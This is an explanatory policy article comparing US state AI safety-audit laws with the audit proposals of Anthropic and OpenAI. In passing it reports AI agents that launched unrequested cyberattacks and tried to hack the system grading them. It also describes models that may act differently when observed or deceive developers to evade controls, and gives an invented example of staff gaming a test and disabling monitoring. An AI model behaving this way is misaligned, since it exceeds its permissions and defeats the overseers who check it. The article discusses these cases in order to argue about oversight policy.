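# Why AI developers disagree about mandatory safety audits

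## What a mandatory safety audit is and what the law requires

A mandatory AI safety audit is a legally required inspection of how an AI company handles the risk that one of its models will help cause a disaster. The company must pay an outsider to conduct it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such audits. The companies that would be audited disagree about them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has backed a series of state mandates, each stricter than the last. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would prefer one national requirement. The head of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews. A number of other companies, investors and trade groups resist mandates.

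The laws apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators chose to measure capability by the computing power used in training. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as in the current California and New York laws, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later retraining. The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Figures like these, which determine who must obey a law, are called its *coverage thresholds*. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it doesn't need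 a safety plan or an auditor.

All three states define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, privacy, copyright or lost jobs.

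A *safety framework* is the developer's own published plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The current statutes call it a "frontier AI framework", and older bills called it a "safety and security protocol". None of the three states sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

### Four kinds of check

People use the word "audit" for at least four kinds of inspection, and a company can pass one while failing another. Larkfield, an invented developer, has revenue of $2 billion and has just trained a model above the computing threshold. In its safety framework, Larkfield makes a promise about biological weapons. Before every release, staff will ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions on virology. If it gets more than 80 percent right, they will add a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The head of safety will sign the result either way. The new model scores 74 percent. The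 head of safety signs, and Larkfield releases the model without a filter.

A *compliance audit* is an outsider's check of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Larkfield's auditor asks for the test records and confirms from the dates that the test came before the release. The auditor also discovers that staff skipped the test for a smaller update in the spring, and reports this as a deviation. These findings are useful because the public would otherwise have only Larkfield's word. But the auditor has no reason to object to the test itself, because Larkfield asked the 200 questions it had promised to ask.

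An *adequacy assessment* is an outsider's judgment of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. A biologist assessing Larkfield would point out that a multiple-choice test reveals little about whether a model can talk a novice through a failed laboratory procedure, and that nobody at Larkfield can explain where the figure of 80 percent came from. Larkfield would therefore pass the compliance audit, because it followed its framework faithfully, but fail the adequacy assessment, because the framework is weak. If it had written an excellent plan and ignored it, an assessor who read only the plan would have approved it, though Larkfield would have failed the compliance audit. The assessor also needs a standard for "good enough", and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that safety benchmarks remain contested.

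A *model evaluation* is a technical test of what a model can do or tends to do. Larkfield's testers spend two weeks with the model and don't review documents. They find that if they break a forbidden request into small, harmless-looking questions, the model gives practical help that the multiple-choice test did not measure. Someone who only read documents would not have found this. Finding no problem would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the testers may not have tried hard enough, and Larkfield may change the model the week after they leave. The testers also would not learn who inside the company can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief would need.

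An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. After a month at Larkfield, the evaluator hears that the team ran the question set five times and filed the lowest score, which the framework did not forbid, and that engineers have been using a stronger, unreleased model with its monitoring switched off. It is harder to predict what an embedded evaluator would miss. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess can come to share their assumptions, and Larkfield can revoke their access. How much the public learns depends on the terms on which Larkfield granted that access.

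### The audit clause from 2024 to 2026

State legislators have been trying to require outside audits since 2024, and the duties an auditor would check have changed considerably in that time.

The first attempt was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. It would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analyzes an earlier draft that set the start date two years later. The auditor would have checked compliance with "the requirements of this section". Under that section, besides keeping its own promises, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, be able to shut its model down, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An auditor could hardly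 have reported on those duties without judging whether the safeguards were reasonable, so the audit came close to an adequacy assessment. Larkfield's 200 questions would probably have failed such an audit. The bill also required a state agency to write rules for auditors, and it exposed auditors to civil penalties if they knowingly misrepresented something material.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that developers should have safety protocols, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

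Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill about transparency the next year. In its analysis of *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on 16 July 2025, the same Assembly committee proposed amendments that included a yearly outside audit. The audit would have checked only whether developers complied with their own protocols, and would have started in 2030 to give what the committee called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, described developers as "defining their own safety protocols", which they would then have to make public and follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

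By September legislators had removed the clause. The committee's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, lists its removal first among the changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 53* (2025), does not require a large developer to hire third parties to assess risk, but it does require the developer to describe its approach to using them and to state with each new model how far outside evaluators took part.

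The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, included an audit requirement when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 27 March 2025, but the amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that both houses passed that June did not. The bill texts therefore show that the requirement was removed before passage, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that the state "initially passed" an audit requirement and later stripped it out.

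The version that passed no longer had an audit clause, but it was strict in other ways. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It became law on 19 December 2025, as the sponsor announced in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Within three weeks Gounardes introduced a replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which repealed the whole article, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and replaced it with duties close to California's.

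### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it made Illinois the third state to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the new element; the California and New York laws, and parts of the European Union's AI Act, generally rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

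The main sentence of the Illinois clause is nearly a copy of the one that New York dropped, but it covers different duties. Every year a large frontier developer must hire an outsider for an "independent audit of compliance" with the duties in the same section of the act. This requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. In the New York draft, as in SB 1047, the audited duties included having appropriate safeguards and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In Illinois, a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models in use inside the company, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

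The Illinois audit therefore tests whether a developer follows its framework far more than whether the framework is good. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of its weights and the decision to release it. An auditor can report that a framework leaves out one of these subjects. But if Larkfield's framework covers all ten badly, the statute gives the auditor no grounds to object.

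Two provisions extend the audit slightly. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including the authority it has given the senior staff in charge of compliance. The section also forbids misleading claims about risk, so an auditor might object if Larkfield announced that its 200 questions had proved the model harmless. However, the act exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

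The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also reads the clause as a check on compliance, and calls it "relatively modest". It adds that several developers have published frameworks full of phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and that no auditor can establish whether a company has broken such a promise. A developer worried about its first audit could make its framework vaguer before 2028, but California already requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

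The Illinois General Assembly requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", but not a license. That competence must include experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the audit must meet generally accepted auditing standards. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and there is no limit on how many years one firm may audit the same developer.

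The act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. It does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor must state in a report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and set out the method, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must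 describe its reasons as far as those concerns allow.

State officials who ask for the report also get it "with redactions". This is weaker than SB 1047 and the first New York draft, which would have let the attorney general demand the full text. But the Illinois act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have thought the state might obtain one.

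Gounardes has since proposed a different arrangement for New York in the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced on 15 May 2026. The state would accredit "third party verifiers", and from 2029 developers could use only those. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, and officials could inspect the unredacted report. The audit would still be a compliance audit, but the verifier would also have to say where a framework needs more clarity and detail before anyone can judge compliance, which would partly address the problem of vague promises.

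Only the Illinois attorney general can sue under the act. A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework, makes a forbidden statement or fails to report a serious incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies subject to the audit requirement, which have revenue just over $500 million. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million, but only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In Illinois, a bad audit report gives the attorney general evidence of a violation but is not itself a violation. The act gives no one the power to halt a model because of an auditor's findings.

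The Illinois act also allows for future federal rules. A developer may satisfy the act by complying with a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The state can designate one only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the act requires.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). As of early December 2026, no state law yet requires a developer to have an outside audit. Only the California law is in force, with a start date of 1 January 2026 according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Singer, Bateman and colleagues concluded in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for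 International Peace, that California would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported from the Illinois signing.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as rewritten in 2026) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish and follow a safety framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
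| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly compliance audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

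## The case for binding audits now: Anthropic

Anthropic wants the US government to require outside testing of developers' most capable models, and to have the power to stop a release when the results are bad. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave the reasons in a June 2026 essay, which Anthropic published with a policy framework. The proposal is much stricter than the Illinois audit or anything Anthropic had supported a year earlier. Amodei presents the change as the second stage of a plan.

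### The argument of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concedes to opponents of regulation that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Both problems applied to AI in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic already believed that future models might help someone make a biological weapon, or might behave dangerously on their own, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could have imposed pointless requirements on companies while missing the real risks.

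Anthropic therefore asked for transparency first. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. If the risks became clearer, legislators could use what they had learned to write narrow rules against the worst ones.

By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that drew worldwide attention that year for its skill at finding security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page with the same title as the essay, the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers can use such a model to break into software as well as defenders can use it to make repairs, so this is good evidence of a present danger from cyberattacks. The essay relies mostly on forecasts for the other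 dangers. Amodei believes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from models acting on their own may come soon after.

Amodei also argues that legislators should act on forecasts because Congress can take several years to pass a law, and AI improves enormously in that time. If they wait for proof of each danger, they will be late. He judged that the measures under discussion in June were already at least a year behind the technology. This argument is in some tension with his account of 2024, when he feared that legislators acting on forecasts might aim at the wrong risks. Anthropic tries to reduce that danger by limiting the rules to a few risks and letting a government agency update them.

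Anthropic (2026), in the framework published with the essay, gives a short reason for having outsiders do the testing: "Self-assessment is not enough." In the essay, Amodei adds that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, so each needs checks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Amodei warned on 30 November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

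If a developer's own staff find a danger the week before launch, delaying the release costs their employer revenue, and a rival may launch in the meantime. The staff under this pressure also decide how hard to look for dangers and how to interpret unclear results. This applies to Anthropic as much as to its competitors.

Amodei concludes that the law should treat frontier models like cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He prefers a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Frontier models would have to undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards.

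### What the framework would require

Anthropic would limit the required tests to four risks that it considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. A model might help people make biological weapons or attack computer systems, or it might act outside its developer's control. The fourth risk is automated research and development, the use of AI to build better AI, which Anthropic includes because it could make the other three worse. The state laws do not list automated research in their definition of catastrophic risk, but they do list chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic does not.

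The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, and that has high revenue or spends heavily on AI. The spending test is meant to cover a company that could train a dangerous model before it had many customers. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train, and suggests that legislators may later need a threshold based on what a model can do.

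| | Illinois act (SB 315) | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Size of developer | Revenue above $500 million | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
| Who checks that the developer follows its own safety framework | An outside auditor, yearly | The developer certifies this itself, yearly |
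| Who judges the level of risk | No outsider | An independent evaluator |
| Outsider's access to the model | Not specified | Access to the most capable models |
| Who publishes the outsider's findings | The developer, with redactions | The evaluator |
| When the outside check begins | 1 January 2028 | Within six months of enactment |

Larkfield, the invented developer with the weak virology quiz, would face a harder test under Anthropic's framework than in Illinois. The evaluator would read Larkfield's unredacted risk report, examine the model, question the staff, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's estimate of the biological danger. This would be an adequacy assessment that includes a model evaluation. But while Illinois has an outsider judge compliance, Anthropic, in June, left that mainly to the developer, which would certify its own compliance and face penalties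 for material misrepresentation.

The framework also includes measures to keep evaluators honest. They would not be allowed a financial interest in the developer, and they could generally publish anything except confidential information. Because companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. It would also like government to develop its own ability to conduct evaluations, and perhaps eventually to replace private evaluators.

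Amodei's essay is firmer than Anthropic's framework about stopping a model. In the framework, Anthropic writes that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, but it offers legislators a range of options and allows them to start with a lighter version. Under the most detailed option, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to ask a court to impose the remedy. By contrast, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarized Amodei's position as a federal agency that could block a release "from Day 1".

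### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to certify the design against published standards. The wing, for example, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. Engineers know how to run that test and what counts as failing it. They have also learned what causes aircraft to fail from decades of flight records and crash investigations.

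AI evaluators lack the settled standards and accident records that aircraft inspectors have. They can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but they can't confidently say what score makes a disaster likely. Models are also less stable than aircraft wings, since developers update them often and they may behave differently when observed. Anthropic takes that last possibility seriously, and its framework would require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls.

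Anthropic does not directly answer this objection in either document, though it concedes much of it in the framework. The company calls the field of frontier AI evaluation "young" and acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Its proposal partly avoids the need for a pass mark because the evaluator would give a reasoned opinion on the developer's own assessment. An expert can usefully say that a company's reasoning is poor without an agreed numerical threshold. Government would develop standards for evaluators and help to fund them.

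Blocking a release on that basis is harder, because the developer will reasonably ask which standard its model failed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks the state of risk assessment makes contested judgment calls unavoidable (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He still supports a blocking power, because he considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public. This seems to be the stronger defense of Amodei's position. The history of aviation is a good reason to give the decision to someone other than the manufacturer, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet decide as precisely about AI.

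Anthropic's framework also differs from aviation in its timing. An airline must obtain its certificate before it flies passengers. Anthropic would require a developer to publish test results when it released a significantly more capable model, and to engage an evaluator "regularly", but the developer would not need the evaluator's approval to release the model. If Larkfield released a model in March, the evaluator's review might appear that summer.

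Drugs, which Amodei also mentions, are in one respect a closer comparison. A regulator can't tell from a molecule's structure whether it is safe, so it relies on trials of each new drug. But Amodei complains in the same essay that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the US or European system, and he wants regulators to speed up. He defends treating AI differently by distinguishing it from the products that people will make with it. He worries more about delay with new medicines, but more about regulators missing a serious risk with AI itself.

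He does not expect the aircraft comparison to last. He writes that governments may need stronger measures than these if models come to resemble nuclear material that someone could make into a weapon.

### From SB 1047 to mandatory audits

Anthropic's first major position on a state mandate was much more hesitant. In 2024 it sent California legislators a "Support if Amended" letter about SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly audits from 2026. The legislators accepted many of its requests. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz judged that the company's compromises had somewhat weakened the bill's protections to meet objections.

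Amodei then gave the amended bill qualified support. In a letter quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), he wrote that some of the bill's burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state used its powers judiciously, and urged officials to focus on catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. In June 2026 Amodei recalled having "mixed feelings" about it because he feared that a law would lock in requirements that later turned out to matter little.

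In 2025, when Anthropic considered the risks still unclear, it supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York and called for a federal transparency standard. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei still described transparency legislation as "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Anthropic then endorsed SB 315, the Illinois audit bill, as did OpenAI, before the legislature passed it in May 2026, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Amodei's June essay lists SB 315 among the transparency laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. That label is surprising for a law that requires an audit, though it fits a compliance audit better than it would fit an adequacy assessment. Amodei's case for having outsiders judge the danger itself came a month after the Illinois vote.

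Two developments over the summer led Amodei to ask for more. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. He also presented evidence about loss of control that his June essay had lacked. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a large group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading their work. The attacks hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same tendencies could do a great deal of damage. He reported that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

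Amodei responded by committing Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators and calling on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Staff of the nonprofit METR have since taken up that role at Anthropic. The evaluators' tasks would include verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, an outside check that the June framework had left out.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation, which cover embedded evaluators, mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, risk assessments, a limit on how far AI can improve itself, and the general pace of development. He also asked for the government to have the power to block a model's training and internal use, as well as its commercial release. An evaluator who sees only finished products would come too late for the danger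 he described in September, which can arise while a company is still using a model privately to build the next one.

### Why Anthropic works through the states

Each state measure that Anthropic has supported requires somewhat more of developers than the last. New York's law sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting serious incidents, and Illinois added the compliance audit. In Massachusetts, Anthropic has split from Google and OpenAI over a proposal to have independent evaluators assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

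Anthropic would prefer a strong federal law, and wrote its June framework mainly for Congress, but it said then that the risks were too urgent to wait for federal action. State laws can pass sooner. Amodei has also said that he saw the early transparency measures as preparation for a faster response later. A legislature that wants to require audits has less to do if developers already publish safety frameworks that an auditor can read. Once several states have strict laws, it is also harder for Congress to override them with a weak federal law, because the loss of protection would be visible.

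In June 2026, Anthropic said that Congress should not preempt state laws (displace them with federal law) unless the federal system was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework for addressing catastrophic risks. Even then, Congress should displace only state rules on the functions it had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators. States would keep their powers over matters like child safety and consumer protection, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued under state law.

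In June a strong enough federal law could have replaced state rules on testing, but by 30 November Amodei wanted states to be able to add to most parts of even a strong law. He wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's work in Washington has not always matched its public position, and criticizes a draft federal bill it was circulating in October as weaker than a rival proposal.

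### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Critics also object that Anthropic is recommending a strict rule for everyone after it would not keep one for itself. From the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company had promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Four months later it asked for laws that could stop any developer's model.

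When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, it said that it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a section on outside review of the company's risk reports, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also removed its promise to pause from this version.

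Its fuller defense, in Amodei's later essays, partly concerns competition. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. In September he had argued that one company can take some steps alone, such as admitting embedded evaluators, but that companies must agree together to limit the pace of progress, sometimes with government support. If that is right, the two positions are consistent, because a developer that stops alone loses customers and researchers while its rivals continue, whereas a law can make all of them stop at once.

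Amodei's other explanation raises more doubt about mandates. In a note to the June essay, he wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly seen its own voluntary rules go wrong. When a company sets itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, he wrote, those that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, and the list may omit some of the biggest risks. Laws are harder to revise than company policies. If Anthropic's experts could not write requirements that lasted three years, there is little reason to expect legislators to do better. The framework addresses this by putting few specific tests in the statute. The law would require an evaluator's judgment, and an agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules should cover.

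In November Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, while competing for customers, and its argument for binding audits is that a developer's judgment of its own models is not enough.

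## The case for one national requirement: OpenAI

OpenAI also wants the law to require outside checks on frontier developers, but it wants Congress to write the main law. It argues that federal agencies have expertise and secret information that states lack, that differing state rules would waste developers' effort, and that a single American standard could become the basis for an international one. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state laws that closely resemble one another. The company reached this position in stages.

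### What OpenAI would require

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation dated 2 June, sets out the plan most fully. It would require Larkfield, the invented developer with the weak virology quiz, to hire an outsider every year to audit its compliance with the federal rules, including whether it followed its own safety framework. Illinois requires much the same audit.

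Before releasing one of the most capable models, Larkfield would also have to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test it. CAISI's testers would measure what the model could do, judge how well the safeguards worked, and recommend changes. They would probably object to the quiz. Larkfield would have to publish their findings and explain how it had responded.

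Between releases, private assessors certified by CAISI would examine Larkfield periodically and report to CAISI. Their priorities would include the company's internal use of powerful models, its security, and its progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

Larkfield could still release the model against CAISI's advice. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. In a June 2026 critique of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the test would therefore be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed.

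This plan is stricter in two ways than the framework Anthropic published eight days later. An outsider would check that developers follow their own safety frameworks, and the government would test a model before its release. But OpenAI ruled out letting CAISI stop a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic wanted the government to eventually have some power of that kind.

### Why OpenAI prefers federal rules

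The argument from expertise is the strongest of the three. A tester may need to know which steps have caused real weapons programs to fail in order to judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen is dangerous, and governments keep such information secret. Federal agencies have that intelligence, specialists in biological and nuclear defense, and secure computers for running the tests. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in a post titled *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (15 July 2026) that states should not have to manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews.

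This is a good reason to have federal experts evaluate models, but a much weaker reason to keep states from requiring compliance audits. An auditor checking whether Larkfield skipped its test in the spring needs the company's records, not classified information. OpenAI seems to accept this distinction. It supports the Illinois audit, but on 9 September Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would prefer the federal government to be the one to require independent technical assessments. That may be why OpenAI supports independent audits in the Massachusetts bill but disagreed with Anthropic over the outside risk assessments proposed there.

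OpenAI's second argument is about what it calls a "patchwork" of state laws. In March 2025, the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 741 pending state bills about AI (Fortune, 2025), but many dealt with subjects other than catastrophic risk, such as discrimination. The three state laws on catastrophic risk are so alike that the patchwork places little burden on developers for now. Where their deadlines for reporting a serious incident differ, Larkfield could meet the shortest.

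Audits could cause more trouble. If New York accepted only auditors it had accredited, as one bill there proposes, and Illinois set its own expectations, Larkfield might have to pay two firms to inspect the same records. OpenAI's blueprint calls for common standards so that one audit could satisfy several jurisdictions.

Lehane added in July that conflicting laws would take resources away from safety, "especially at start-ups and small companies". But small companies are exempt from the Illinois audit, and Lehane wrote in September that frontier safety rules should cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Small companies have little to fear from the laws that OpenAI has endorsed, though they would have reason to worry if a state lowered its revenue threshold.

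The international argument is that other countries can negotiate with Washington but not with fifty state legislatures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze risks, and give participating countries access to the technology if they follow the rules. A national law would make that offer more credible. The European Union's existing code of practice for advanced models, which OpenAI has signed, is another possible starting point for international standards.

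### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its interim strategy *reverse federalism*. Under this strategy, several large states would pass matching laws, which would become a national standard in practice, and Congress would later write that standard into federal law.

Lehane explained the reasoning in a May 2026 interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Congress was deadlocked, and large Democratic states were going to regulate AI whatever the industry wanted, so the only question was what rules they would pass. OpenAI could try to get the states to pass laws that "mirror" each other. Lehane took the idea from data privacy, where technology lobbyists had got nearly identical laws passed in many states while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates widely regard those laws as too favorable to the industry, particularly because they don't let people sue over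 violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly to win back public confidence in AI.

In his July post he listed three core elements that every state should adopt:

- Developers document a safety framework, assess the risks of their frontier models, and publish the assessments and results.
- They report serious safety incidents.
- Independent, objective auditors hold them to account.

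He wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on these elements, but only Illinois requires an audit. The audit was a late addition to the plan. While the Illinois bill was in committee, Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of small AI companies called the American Innovators Network, objected that it departed from the agreed approach. He said three states were supposed to follow the same framework in the first year, according to Schweikert (2026) in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. OpenAI supported the bill anyway and put a yearly audit into its blueprint for Congress a few weeks later.

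One difficulty with this strategy is that a state can strengthen the common standard only by first departing from it, as Illinois did. In July Lehane warned against "policy creep", the gradual addition of further requirements. In September he wrote that states should "raise the bar" and that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He has not explained how a legislature can tell a welcome improvement from the start of a patchwork. So far OpenAI has judged each proposal separately.

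The strategy has already had some effect. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws have effectively created a national compliance standard, since federal legislation is unlikely in the near term.

### OpenAI's earlier positions

OpenAI was less supportive of mandates before 2026. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, and Politico reports that its lobbyists urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill. In March 2025 Lehane asked the federal government for a "voluntary partnership" with AI companies and for relief from "overly burdensome state laws", according to Fortune.

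On 11 August 2025, while California legislators were considering SB 53, Lehane (2025) offered Newsom an alternative in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. California would treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European code, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication and that national bodies could run tests "that a state simply cannot do".

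OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had also committed to letting CAISI evaluate its models. Its proposal would have let it satisfy California law with steps it had already taken or promised. SB 53 still contained its audit clause at the time, and the proposal might have let a developer with a federal testing agreement avoid that audit, even though testing a model's abilities does not show whether the company keeps its safety promises.

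Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 1047, SB 53 and the New York law. Calvin opposes the company, which subpoenaed him over his work on the California law. But Lehane also told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors' offices. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one interested party engineered his decisions.

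### The contest in Illinois

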